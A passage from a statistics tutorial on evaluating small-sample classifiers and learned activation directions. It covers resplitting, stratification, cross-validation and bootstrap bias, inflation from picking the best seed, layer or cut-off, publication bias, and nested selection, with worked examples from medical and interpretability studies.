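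In leave-one-out cross-validation with N examples labelled 0 or 1, holding out a positive leaves a training set whose average label is 1/(N − 1) lower than if a negative had been held out. Across the N rounds, the training average and the held-out label therefore have a correlation of exactly −1. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a predictor that outputs the negative of the training average, which reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on random data. The paper also shows that real classifiers suffer from a milder form of this bias.

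Ordinary classifiers err in the opposite direction, because they tend to predict values close to the training average. Austin and colleagues generated random labels and random features, so that any fair test should give an average AUROC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23, and with a strong penalty it scored 0. The penalty pushes the weights towards zero until the prediction is little more than the share of positives in the training set, and that share is always slightly lower when the held-out example is positive. Ranking all the held-out predictions together therefore put the positives below the negatives.

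The effect shrinks with larger holdout sets and disappears if every training set has exactly the same class balance. Where that isn't possible, Austin and colleagues randomly drop one training example from the class opposite to the held-out one. On 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 examples, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. For four published medical models covering three prediction tasks, the gain was only about 0.005 to 0.02. The problem seems serious mainly when the signal is weak or the penalty is strong.

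Holding out exactly 5 honest and 5 dishonest answers keeps the class balance fixed, which prevents this bias in the pool of 40. It does not control for other properties of the answers, such as topic or wording.

One such case came up in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks. He had trained logistic-regression probes on two sets of 1,500 statements. The statements in `cities` place cities in countries, sometimes wrongly, and `neg_cities` contains their negations, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks used LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations over the final full stop, training on 80% of the statements and testing on the rest. When he repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, some of the probes scored below 50%.

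Accuracies far below 50% puzzled readers, since a probe with nothing to learn should do no worse than guessing. One commenter called them "sketchy". Chance variation in the test examples is a poor explanation for scores that low, because with 600 test statements, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points.

Marks suggested that a probe might pick up on particular words. Suppose the pool contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If five true and three false ones go into training, a probe may learn that "India" signals truth, but the two left for testing are both false. Of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten for training, 20 include five statements with one label and three with the other, and 25 include four of each. A rule that predicts the more common training label, and guesses when there is a tie, is always wrong in the 20 unbalanced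 cases and right half the time in the others, for an average accuracy of 28%. A dataset of 3,000 statements contains many such small groups, so its overall size does little to prevent this.

This result depends on the ten statements being exactly balanced. If a coin toss had decided each label, the training labels would carry no information about the test labels, and the same rule would average 50%. The truth datasets, however, are balanced by design. Each statement and its negation use almost the same words but have opposite labels, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, whatever the probe learned from the shared words pushes it toward the wrong label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split would prevent this.

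Marks accepted that the training and test statements weren't independent and reran the probes on 10,000 inputs made from randomly generated text to check that scores far below chance wouldn't appear with more data. The new inputs were not pairs of statements and negations, so the check can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of removing the pairing. Another suggestion was to draw the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset, perhaps taking 500 training and 100 test statements from each of the two original sets. The draws would be independent, but about 28% of the test statements would also appear in the training set.

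## Repeating the split and reading the distribution of scores

A researcher can measure how much a holdout score depends on the split by resplitting the same pool many times. Each resplit gives one score, and together the scores form the resplit distribution, which shows what the researcher might have reported with a different random split. *Model validation in machine learning* calls this procedure repeated hold-out. It is also known as random subsampling or Monte Carlo cross-validation.

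### The procedure

For the pool of 40 answers, the steps are:

1. Fix the holdout size in advance, as a count for each class. Here it is 5 honest and 5 dishonest answers.
2. Draw that many answers at random from each class, and put the rest in the training set.
3. Fit everything again on the training set alone, including the direction, the cut-off and any other choice that depends on the data.
4. Score the new direction on the held-out answers.
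5. Put all 40 answers back and repeat from step 2 with a new random draw.
6. Keep every score, together with the prediction for each held-out answer.

Step 2 stratifies the split by drawing from each class separately. Without stratification, only 28% of the possible ten-answer holdout sets contain five answers of each class, and about 6% contain eight or more of one class. The problem is worse when one class is rare. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 120 observations, 20 of them positive, and a holdout set of 18. An unstratified holdout set contains three positives on average, but 15% of the time it contains one or none. If it contains one, a classifier could miss it and still get 17 of 18 right. Keeping groups of related examples on the same side of the split takes priority over balancing the classes.

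Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Simon (2006), in an editorial in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, insists that the whole model-building algorithm must be rerun from scratch on each reduced training set, and adds that biomedical scientists, statisticians and computer scientists often overlook this. With learned directions, the likely mistake is in choosing the layer. If a researcher picks the best of 32 layers using all 40 labels before resplitting, the choice already depends on the held-out labels. This biases every resplit in the same direction, so the scores look both high and stable.

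*Model validation in machine learning* illustrates how large such an advantage can get, using constructed figures for 60 examples with random labels and thousands of pure-noise features. Selecting features on the full dataset gives 93.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% when they are selected again within each training set.

To test a classifier on many splits, the researcher computes the activations only once, because they don't depend on the split. Each new difference of means then takes a fraction of a second. Steering takes longer because the model has to generate new text with each new vector. A hundred resplits of the pool of 40 would take 1,000 steered answers, compared with 10 for a single split.

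### One direction, many holdout sets

To see the effect of the draw alone, suppose the direction never changes. It came from other data, and it classifies 28 of the 40 answers correctly. The researcher holds out ten answers at random, ignoring their class. The number of correct ones among the ten then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

P(k correct) = C(28, k) × C(12, 10 − k) / C(40, 10)

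Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are 847,660,528 possible holdout sets, and the direction gets exactly seven right in 260,488,800 of them, or 31%.

| Score on ten held-out answers | Share of all possible splits |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 24.2% |
| 0.7 | 30.7% |
| 0.6 | 22.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% |
| 0.4 or less | 2.6% |

About 11% of splits give a score of 0.9 or more and about 12% give 0.5 or less, although the direction, the answers and the labels are the same throughout. Nearly one split in four would give a badly misleading score for a direction that is right on 70% of the pool.

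The standard deviation of these scores is 0.127, a little less than the 0.145 from the coin-toss formula. The scores vary less because the holdout answers are drawn without replacement, so each correct answer drawn leaves one fewer in the rest of the pool. Multiplying the coin-toss figure by √((40 − 10)/(40 − 1)), or 0.88, corrects for this. If the researcher could hold out all 40 answers, the factor would be zero and the score would always be 0.70.

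Stratification hardly changes the spread in this example. Holding out five answers from each class gives a standard deviation of 0.129 if the direction classifies 14 answers in each class correctly, and 0.116 if it classifies 18 honest and 10 dishonest answers correctly. In a balanced pool, stratification mainly helps by preventing the bias that Austin and colleagues found.

When the researcher refits the direction for each split, the scores also vary with the training set. No simple general formula gives the distribution of scores in this case, so the researcher has to estimate it by repeating the split.

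### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the pool, splits it into k equal parts, or folds, and holds out each fold once. With four folds, the pool of 40 gives four scores, each from 30 training answers and 10 held-out ones. Because each answer is held out exactly once, a fixed direction that is right on 28 of the 40 answers has an average score of exactly 0.70 for any shuffle. If the average accuracy differs between shuffles, the difference must come from refitting the direction on each training set.

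Repeated k-fold runs k-fold on several shuffles of the pool. Twenty-five shuffles into four stratified folds give 100 scores, which can serve as a resplit distribution. Each answer is held out exactly 25 times, whereas with 100 separate draws one answer might be held out 16 times and another 34 times. Stratified folds need at least as many examples of each class as there are folds, so a pool with three positives allows at most three folds.

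Scores from single folds vary much more than averages over all folds. *Model validation in machine learning* gives a constructed example in which accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across 20 unstratified holdout sets of 18 observations, but 1.2 points across 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation. The tutorial credits stratification with removing an avoidable source of variation, but most of the difference probably arises because each five-fold average covers all 120 observations, while each holdout score covers only 18. A researcher who wants to know how far off a single split could have been therefore needs the scores of single holdout sets.

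In leave-one-out cross-validation, each direction is trained on 39 of the 40 answers, so it is close to the full-pool direction. But the accuracy on each held-out answer is either 0 or 1, so the distribution isn't useful, and computing AUROC requires ranking together scores from 40 different directions. A researcher could in principle run all 240 million stratified splits of the pool, and resplitting takes a random sample of them.

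*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises medical researchers against splitting and recommends a form of the bootstrap instead. The researcher fits the model on the whole pool and scores it on the same pool, which gives too high a score. To estimate the excess, the researcher draws a bootstrap sample from the pool, fits a new model to it, and subtracts the new model's score on the pool from its score on the sample. The researcher repeats this for about 500 samples and subtracts the average difference, called the optimism, from the first score.

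The bootstrap optimism correction works well for a model with 14 predictors and hundreds of patients, but it can fail badly for learned directions, because a probe with more dimensions than examples can fit random labels perfectly. With a pool of 40 examples, a bootstrap sample of the same size contains on average 64% of the pool. A probe trained on that sample with random labels gets all of those examples right and about half of the rest by chance, so it scores 82% on the full pool. The estimated optimism is the difference between 100% and 82%, or 18 points, which leaves a worthless probe with a corrected accuracy of 82%. Resplitting avoids this because no example is in both the training and holdout sets of a split.

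### How many examples to hold out

The equal-noise model from the previous section can quantify the trade-off between measuring a direction precisely and having enough examples to fit it. If the true class means are 6 apart instead of 10, still with 4,096 dimensions and a noise standard deviation of 1, a direction fitted to all 40 answers would have an expected accuracy of 80% with an ideal cut-off.

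| Held out of 40 | Training examples per class | Expected accuracy | Standard deviation of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 79% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 15 | 77% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 10 | 73% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 5 | 67% | 0.09 |

Holding out 30 answers gives the steadiest score, but the direction being scored is 13 points worse than the one the researcher would get from the whole pool. The direction learned with only four answers held out is close to the whole-pool direction, but its score is a poor measure of how well it works.

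Averaging over many resplits reduces the noise from the draw but can't make up for small training sets, so someone who plans to resplit can use a smaller holdout set than someone who will split only once. Rare classes also limit the choice of holdout size. With 50 patients and five positive cases, an 80/20 split holds out one positive.

### What to report

The median and a few percentiles describe a resplit distribution better than its mean alone. For the fixed direction that is right on 28 of 40 answers, the median is 0.7, the middle half of the scores runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.5 and 0.9. The range is less informative because it widens as the number of resplits grows. There is a 27% chance of at least one perfect score in 20 resplits, and one is almost certain in 1,000. A paper that gives the range should also give the number of resplits.

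A histogram is worth including, with one bar for each of the eleven possible accuracies. A smoothed curve would make the scores look more finely graded than they are.

Readers also need the absolute counts. *Plasma microRNA profiling*, a study of blood tests for lymphoma, trained its classifier on 1,000 random halves of the samples and tested it each time on the other half. For one type of lymphoma, the median error rate was 11.8% (two errors in 17 samples), and the middle half of the error rates ran from 5.9% (one error) to 17.6% (three errors). Each misclassified sample therefore adds 5.9 percentage points to the error rate.

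The predictions saved in step 6 show which answers cause the errors. An answer that nearly every direction misclassifies when it is held out may have the wrong label, or may differ from the rest of its class in a way worth investigating. One that is misclassified about half the time is probably close to the cut-off.

### Where a published split falls

Suppose a paper reports a score of 0.8 from one split of the pool of 40. A reader who has the data can check whether that split was typical by resplitting the pool many times and finding the percentile of 0.8 among the new scores. The resplits must use the paper's holdout size, stratification and fitting method, because a different holdout size, for example, would give a different distribution.

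Because so few scores are possible, the published score's percentile depends on how ties are counted. If the resplits follow the table for the fixed direction, 64% of them score below 0.8, 24% score exactly 0.8 and 11% score higher. The published score of 0.8 is then at the 64th percentile if ties don't count and at the 89th if they do. Counting half of the ties puts it at the 77th, and would put a published score of 0.9 at the 94th. Since papers differ in how they treat ties, it is safest to report the shares below, equal to and above the published score.

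This percentile shows whether the split was typical of this pool, but not whether the direction is real. If the labels were random, most resplits would score around 0.5, so a published score of 0.5 would be typical but no better than chance. If most resplits in another pool scored 0.9 or more, a published score of 0.8 would be an unlucky result for a good direction.

Ignoring ties, a single random split scores above the 95th percentile of the resplit distribution one time in twenty, however good or bad the direction is, so an extreme percentile doesn't prove misconduct. The same percentile could come from luck or from a researcher who kept splitting until the score looked good, which Collins and colleagues compare to p-hacking. In both cases, the median score across resplits summarizes the method's performance on this pool better than the published score does.

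### Resplits of real datasets

*A miRNA expression signature that separates between normal and malignant prostate tissues* used 38 tissue samples, almost as many as the pool of 40. The researchers wanted to tell tumours from normal tissue by their levels of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. They selected informative microRNAs using 28 samples, sorted the other 10 into clusters by those microRNAs, and counted a sample as an error if most of its cluster belonged to the other class. They did this for 15 random splits.

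| Errors among 10 held-out samples | Number of splits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |

The average error rate was 15%. With a single split, the researchers would have had about a one-in-four chance of reporting perfect separation, and the same chance of reporting an accuracy of 70% or less. All these accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the held-out samples' own labels to decide which class each cluster stood for. The paper calls the procedure 15-fold cross-validation, but the splits were separate random draws, so some samples may have been held out more often than others.

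Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026) checked their own published split in a larger medical study, *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*. They tried to predict which patients would need another operation after surgery for a collection of blood between the brain and the skull. They had 564 patients, 170 of whom had a recurrence, and held out 142. Their main model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.688 on the test set. When they refitted the model on each of 20 new splits, the AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707 and a standard deviation of 0.041. The original score was about half a standard deviation below the mean, so the published split was fairly typical.

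Even with 142 test patients, the same method could have produced a score that looked poor or one that looked fairly good. The spread in scores is about what sampling theory predicts. The 95% confidence interval for the original score, 0.590 to 0.772, implies a standard deviation of 0.046. Correcting for drawing a quarter of a fixed pool reduces this to 0.040, so the choice of test patients could account for nearly all of the variation.

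For each new split, Hamou and colleagues kept the model settings they had tuned on the original training set, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the split. On average, three-quarters of the patients in each new test set had therefore been in the data used to choose the settings. This probably inflated the scores only slightly, because there were only 36 combinations of settings to choose from.

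The same study shows how a single split can distort a comparison between models. A simple logistic regression with six predictors had an AUROC of 0.766 on the original test set, compared with 0.688 for the main model. But in cross-validation on the training set, the simple model did slightly worse, at 0.699 against 0.713. The study repeated the split only for the main model. If the simple model's scores vary as much as the main model's, 0.766 is 1.6 standard deviations above its cross-validated average, so much of its lead may be due to that particular test set.

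Comparing methods is fairer when they all use the same resplits. In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images*, Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods for spotting defective nuts, using the same five splits for each method. The dataset had 799 nuts in 101 X-ray scans, and they kept all nuts from one scan on the same side of each split. They initialised the models with the same random seed each time, so that only the split changed. No method came first on every split, and the best method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on healthy and defective nuts, ranged from 83.8% to 88.9%.

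The methods tended to do well or badly on the same splits, which Sportelli and colleagues attribute largely to which scans supplied the healthy nuts in the test set. A researcher comparing a linear probe with a difference of means should therefore subtract their scores within each split and look at the distribution of differences, since much of the luck affects both methods and cancels out. In the hazelnut study, the best method's cut-off, which was chosen anew on each split, also varied, ranging from 0.42 to 0.78. A single split would have produced only one cut-off, so the researchers could not have seen that it was unstable.

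Collins and colleagues studied how dataset size affects a split. They used records from CRASH-2, a clinical trial with 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They drew 500 random samples of each size, starting at 200 patients, and split each sample 70/30. On the larger part, they fitted a logistic regression with four real predictors of death and ten noise variables. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. With samples of 200, the test scores were much lower on average and varied widely.

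Both results fit the trade-off in holdout size. A training set of 140 patients contains about 21 deaths, which is very few for 14 predictors, and a test set of 60 contains about nine. With a 90/10 split, the test set has only 20 patients and about three deaths, and the scores varied even more. Each of the 500 samples was a fresh selection of patients, so the spread in scores also includes differences between samples, which resplitting one sample of 200 patients could not have shown.

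Cancer researchers had met the problem two decades earlier, when they began to predict patients' outcomes from the activity of thousands of genes. They usually looked for a "signature", a set of genes whose activity differed between patients with good and bad outcomes, in one training set and tested it on one validation set. In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005) reanalysed the data from the seven largest such studies, using many random training sets. In five of the seven, the signatures classified patients no better than chance, and the published results were more optimistic than the new ones.

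The signatures also depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. A difference of means changes with its training examples in a similar way, and some of the methods were closely related to it. *Identifying genes that contribute most to good classification in microarrays*, which used repeated 50/50 and 80/20 splits, computed the average expression of the selected genes in each class. Subtracting one average from the other gives a difference of means. The paper advises researchers to look for genes that appear often in rules that perform well across many splits.

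Ioannidis (2005) suggested in *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment on the reanalysis, that researchers may have picked the best-performing pair of training and validation sets, perhaps without realising it. Fixing the method and generating many random pairs guards against this, and he recommended it as routine. He thought validation by completely independent teams was perhaps more important.

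None of the studies of learned directions discussed so far has resplit the pool behind a published direction to see where the original score falls among the new scores. Tyagi and Heimersheim come closest with their ten reshuffled splits, but they had no earlier split to check. The check would be easy for many published probes. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's moral concepts has 40 pairs, so there are about 77 million ways to choose the 8 test pairs, and refitting a probe on the other 32 takes moments.

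## How a single split comes to give an extreme score

A direction that typically scores 0.7 on ten held-out answers can appear in a paper with a score of 0.9. This can happen through luck alone. It can also happen because the researcher kept the best of several scores, or because low scores are rarely published. Readers can't tell from the score which of these happened, but they can work out how large each effect could be.

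### Luck on the first try

By definition, one split in twenty scores in the top 5% of the resplit distribution. How far those scores are from the median depends on the size of the holdout set. For the fixed direction that is right on 28 of 40 answers, the median score is 0.7 and the 95th percentile is 0.9. If the direction were right on 280 of 400 answers and the researcher held out 100, the 95th percentile would be only about 0.77.

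Chance can raise or lower the score from a single split, so if everyone split once and published the result regardless, disappointing scores would be about as common as impressive ones.

### Picking the best of several splits

A random split depends on a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, and changing the seed takes a moment. Suppose that a share q of all splits reaches some score. The chance that k independent splits all miss it is (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one reaches it is

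1 − (1 − q)^k

For a score of 0.9 and the direction above, q is 11.3%.

| Splits tried | Chance that the best score is at least 0.9 | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.92 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.98 |

The direction and the 40 answers are the same in every row. A researcher who kept changing the seed until the score reached 0.9 would need about nine tries on average. Someone could do this without intending to deceive, by fixing a bug, rerunning the code with a new seed and stopping once the result looks right.

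If the researcher reports how many splits they tried, readers can take that number into account. A score of 0.9 is unusual for a single split, but it is slightly below the average best score from 20 splits.

### Choosing the layer, prompts and cut-off

The same thing happens when a researcher scores several versions of a direction on one holdout set and reports the best. With 32 layers, three token positions and five prompt sets, there are 480 scores to choose from, and more if the researcher also varies the steering strength.

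These options usually inflate the best score less than the same number of independent ones would. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so directions fitted to them tend to misclassify the same answers. If two layers give identical predictions, trying the second can't raise the best score.

Suppose that k options are equally good, with a true accuracy of μ, and that their scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another. Each score's error then has a part that all the options share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Choosing the best option exploits only the second part. If the errors follow bell curves, the average best score is

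μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × m

where m is the average maximum of k independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.07 for 32.

For example, suppose that directions from 32 layers are all useless and the holdout set has 40 examples, so σ is 0.079. The best accuracy would average 0.66 if the layers' scores were independent, 0.62 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.55 with a correlation of 0.9. In the last case, choosing among 32 layers inflates the score about as much as choosing among two or three independent ones. But the layers still share the luck of the split, so if the holdout set happens to be easy, they all score well, including the one the researcher picks.

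Different prompt sets test the direction on different examples, so the chance errors in their scores are less correlated than those of neighbouring layers. Picking the best score from five prompt sets can therefore inflate it more than picking the best from five neighbouring layers.

Choosing the cut-off on the holdout set doesn't affect AUROC, but it can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a useless direction ranks five positive and five negative examples in random order. In 45 of the 252 possible orders, or 18%, some cut-off gives an accuracy of at least 0.8. Random guessing reaches that accuracy only 5.5% of the time. The accuracy at the best cut-off averages 0.65, but it would average only 0.52 with 500 examples per class.

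### Tuning on data with no signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect of such choices on at least 1,000 simulated pools of 40 examples, 20 per class. Each example had 6,000 features, none of which differed between the classes. One of their classifiers, shrunken centroids, is closely related to the difference of means. It moves the class averages towards the overall average so that weak features drop out, then assigns each example to the class with the nearer average.

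For each pool, the amount of shrinkage was set to whatever gave the lowest cross-validated error. In 18.5% of the pools, that error was below 30%, so a researcher would have reported an accuracy above 70%. For a second type of classifier, with two settings to tune, this happened in 38% of the pools. On new data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance. Guessing 40 labels by coin toss would give an error below 30% only 0.3% of the time. Tuning explains only part of the difference, because correlation between the errors within one cross-validation also makes extreme scores more common.

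Varoquaux ran a similar experiment on real brain scans of one person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other session, so the expected accuracy was 50%. He applied almost 50 standard analysis pipelines, which differed in the classifier, the amount of smoothing and the number of brain locations used. With all 12 sessions, their cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The best accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

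The average over all the pipelines also changed with the choice of sessions. Luck that affected all the pipelines together would cause this, although Varoquaux notes that changes in the person's attention could too. The 71% score therefore probably reflects both a favourable set of sessions and a favourable pipeline.

### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Seeds also affect the training of neural networks, for example through the starting weights and the order of the data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) tested whether networks whose seeds gave them high test scores are really better. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small image classifier, changing only the seed, and split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that real differences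 in quality accounted for about a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

Selecting the seed of a split helps even less. If the direction is fixed, a lucky seed changes only the test examples, so none of the gain carries over to new data. If the researcher refits the direction, a little may carry over. In the earlier equal-noise example, the true accuracies of different vectors typically differed by less than one percentage point, while testing on ten examples added noise with a standard deviation of about five points. The true accuracy of a vector that scores ten points above average is therefore probably less than half a point above average.

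Jordan also found cases where seeds did matter. When fine-tuning BERT-large, an early language model, some seeds produced much better models than others, and those models did well on both validation and test data. Seeds also mattered more when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. But a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights had almost the same accuracy every time, with a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points.

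Later work is similarly mixed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) studied the share of images for which software can prove that small changes won't alter a network's answer. It compared this share on two halves of a test set for ten networks with different seeds. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.31 for photographs of Martian frost. However, a correlation of 0.31 from ten networks has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8, and it is the lowest of several, so it is weak evidence about whether luck on one half carries over to the other in that dataset.

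Training noise can be larger than the error from a finite test set. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between repeated fine-tuning runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. Looking for a good seed in advance doesn't help. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds across a range of language tasks and found none that was consistently better.

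A researcher with several runs can avoid the problem by testing a typical one. *LODESTAR* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among candidate answers to questions, reports the average of three training runs and bases its statistical tests on the median run. But all three runs share one split, so the small spread between them doesn't include variation due to the choice of split.

### Choosing among 100 seeds for Gemini

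Researchers can choose a seed without inflating the final score if they don't use the test data to choose it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies with different seeds, kept the one with the lowest loss (a weighted error rate) on validation data, and reported its loss on separate test data.

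Selecting a copy of each probe helped only a little. On average across the types of probe, the selected copy's test loss was 0.008 lower than that of the copy with the median validation loss, and the median improvement was 0.003. For one type, the selected copy's test loss was slightly higher. Selection reduced the simplest linear probe's test loss from 0.064 to 0.062, while the best type of probe had a test loss of 0.025 even with its median copy.

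If Kramár and colleagues had picked each copy by its test loss, the apparent improvement would have averaged 0.021. Some of the extra gain might have been real, because their test sets included kinds of prompts missing from the validation data, such as very long ones. Jordan found that seeds can differ in quality under such a shift. But they would have needed another test set to separate the real gain from luck.

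Kramár and colleagues also estimated how much the result depended on the particular 100 seeds. An ordinary bootstrap works badly here, because the copy with the lowest validation loss appears in 63% of resamples and is selected whenever it appears. Instead, they fitted a smooth distribution to the 100 pairs of validation and test losses, drew 100 new pairs from it, and recorded the test loss of the pair with the lowest validation loss. Repeating the draw 20,000 times gave a 95% interval.

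That interval leaves out the error from a finite test set. With a holdout set of ten examples, this error would be by far the larger part of the uncertainty for most linear probes.

To compare types of probe, they used a related bootstrap in which each type got the same 100 tries. Their selected probe beat the linear probes in every bootstrap sample but beat another leading design in only 51% of them.

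They were less strict about a combined system in which a probe passes uncertain cases to a language model. They varied its thresholds and plotted the results on test data, and saw no problem with this because they were varying only one parameter. Judging by the cut-off example above, this is reasonable with a large test set but not with ten examples.

### High scores get written up

A paper can also report an extreme score when nobody tried a second split or layer. Suppose 20 researchers each look for a direction for a different concept, no such direction exists for any of the concepts, and each researcher tests on ten held-out examples. There is a 68% chance that at least one of them reaches an accuracy of 0.8 or higher. If only researchers with high scores write papers, readers won't see the other results.

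This filter inflates the scores of small studies most, because those scores vary most. Varoquaux plotted reported accuracy against sample size for brain-imaging studies from several reviews, and accuracy generally fell as samples grew. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. If the studies had been sound and comparable, more data should have left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

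The pattern has other possible explanations besides selective publication. Larger studies often include more varied patients and equipment, which may make classification harder. Varoquaux raises this possibility but points to an autism study in which pooling data from several sites improved prediction. Choices made on test data could also produce the pattern because, like selective publication, they have a larger effect in small samples.

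*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) combines the two effects in a model. In the model, true accuracy rises towards a limit as the sample size grows. Random error and the inflation from reusing test data both shrink inversely with the square root of the sample size. Teams publish only results above a threshold.

In one simulated setting, true accuracy averages 65% with 20 examples and 77% with 1,000. If teams publish only accuracies above 75%, the published results average 84% with 20 examples and 79% with 1,000, so classifiers would seem to get worse with more data. Without any reuse of test data, the published average with 20 examples would still be 81%, so selective publication accounts for most of the inflation in this setting.

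Saidi and colleagues also applied the model to published studies to estimate the best accuracy each field could reach. Later large studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia reported accuracies within the estimated ranges. For autism, the range was 80% to 93%, but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. The correction may therefore not remove all of the inflation.

### Nested selection

No analysis of one pool can recover the studies that went unpublished. A researcher can, however, stop their own choices from inflating the score by making every choice inside the training set of each resplit. This is nested selection. For the pool of 40 answers and a choice among 32 layers, the steps are:

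1. Hold out 5 honest and 5 dishonest answers, which leaves 30 for training.
2. Divide those 30 into five folds of 6, with 3 answers from each class.
3. For each layer, fit a direction to four folds and score it on the fifth, until every fold has served as the test once.
4. Pick the layer with the best average score and fit a new direction there to all 30 answers.
5. Score that direction once on the 10 held-out answers.
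6. Put all 40 answers back, draw a new split and repeat, keeping a record of the chosen layers.

If the researcher also has to choose a token position, cut-off or steering strength, each combination counts as one option in step 3. The split seed is not an option, because the result includes every resplit.

The scores from step 5 describe the whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a direction. To get a vector for use, the researcher applies steps 2 to 4 to all 40 answers. If the chosen layer keeps changing between resplits, the data don't clearly favour any one layer.

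The statistician Stone had already proposed nested cross-validation as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice", according to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*. Varma and Simon showed that it removed almost all the bias in their simulations. Vabalas and colleagues tested it on random noise and got unbiased scores at every sample size, whereas ordinary cross-validation with tuning was still biased with 1,000 examples. A single split was also unbiased if the test data played no part in developing the classifier, so such a split can still give an extreme score, but only by chance.

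### When few examples remain to choose with

Classification needs little extra computing. A hundred resplits with five folds and 32 layers require 16,000 differences of means, all computed from the same stored activations. Steering needs much more. Choosing among five strengths in the same way would take 15,000 steered answers, in addition to the 1,000 for the final scores.

The larger drawback is that each step has less data. Each direction in step 3 is trained on only 24 answers, and each layer's average score comes from 30 answers, so that score has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 0.75 and another 0.70. If their scores are independent, the researcher picks the better layer only about 67% of the time. The problem is worse for rare classes. If the pool has five positive examples and one is held out, only four remain for both fitting the directions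 and choosing the layer.

Nested selection makes the procedure look slightly worse than it is, mainly because it fits the direction to fewer answers. The final choice of layer will use the whole pool, but using all 40 answers would raise the chance of picking the better layer only from 67% to 69%. The choice is unreliable either way, and picking the layer on the holdout set would only hide this.

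Reporting the score from step 3 without an outer holdout set doesn't solve the problem. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, tried this with different amounts of data left out. The chosen model still looked too good with 40% left out, and it looked too bad with 80% left out. The two errors cancel at some proportion in between, but that proportion depends on the dataset and the number of models, so a researcher can't know it in advance.

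Having fewer choices helps more. According to the same study, the bias may be negligible when a researcher compares only a few stable models. With 40 answers, a researcher could choose the layer in advance using a different dataset, or average the scores from several layers instead of picking one.

Choosing between entirely different methods is harder to handle. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* found considerable bias from reporting only the best of 124 results. It accepts nested selection for tuning a method's settings, but is more cautious about using it to choose the method, because the average score would then mix different methods and the process could require a great deal of computation. Mixing methods matters less if the researcher wants to evaluate the whole selection procedure and reports how often it picked each method.

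*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) proposes a method that leaves more data for fitting. The researcher runs ordinary cross-validation for every option and stores the predictions in a table, with one row for each answer and one column for each option. They draw 40 rows with replacement, pick the option that does best on those rows, and score it on the rows that were not drawn. Averaging these scores over many draws corrects for the bias from picking the best option, without fitting any more directions.

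This avoids the flaw that made the earlier bootstrap correction fail for learned directions, because each answer's prediction in the table comes from a direction fitted without that answer. But each draw leaves out only about 15 of the 40 answers on average, and if one class is rare, those 15 may include none of its examples.

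## Why repeated splits do not multiply the data

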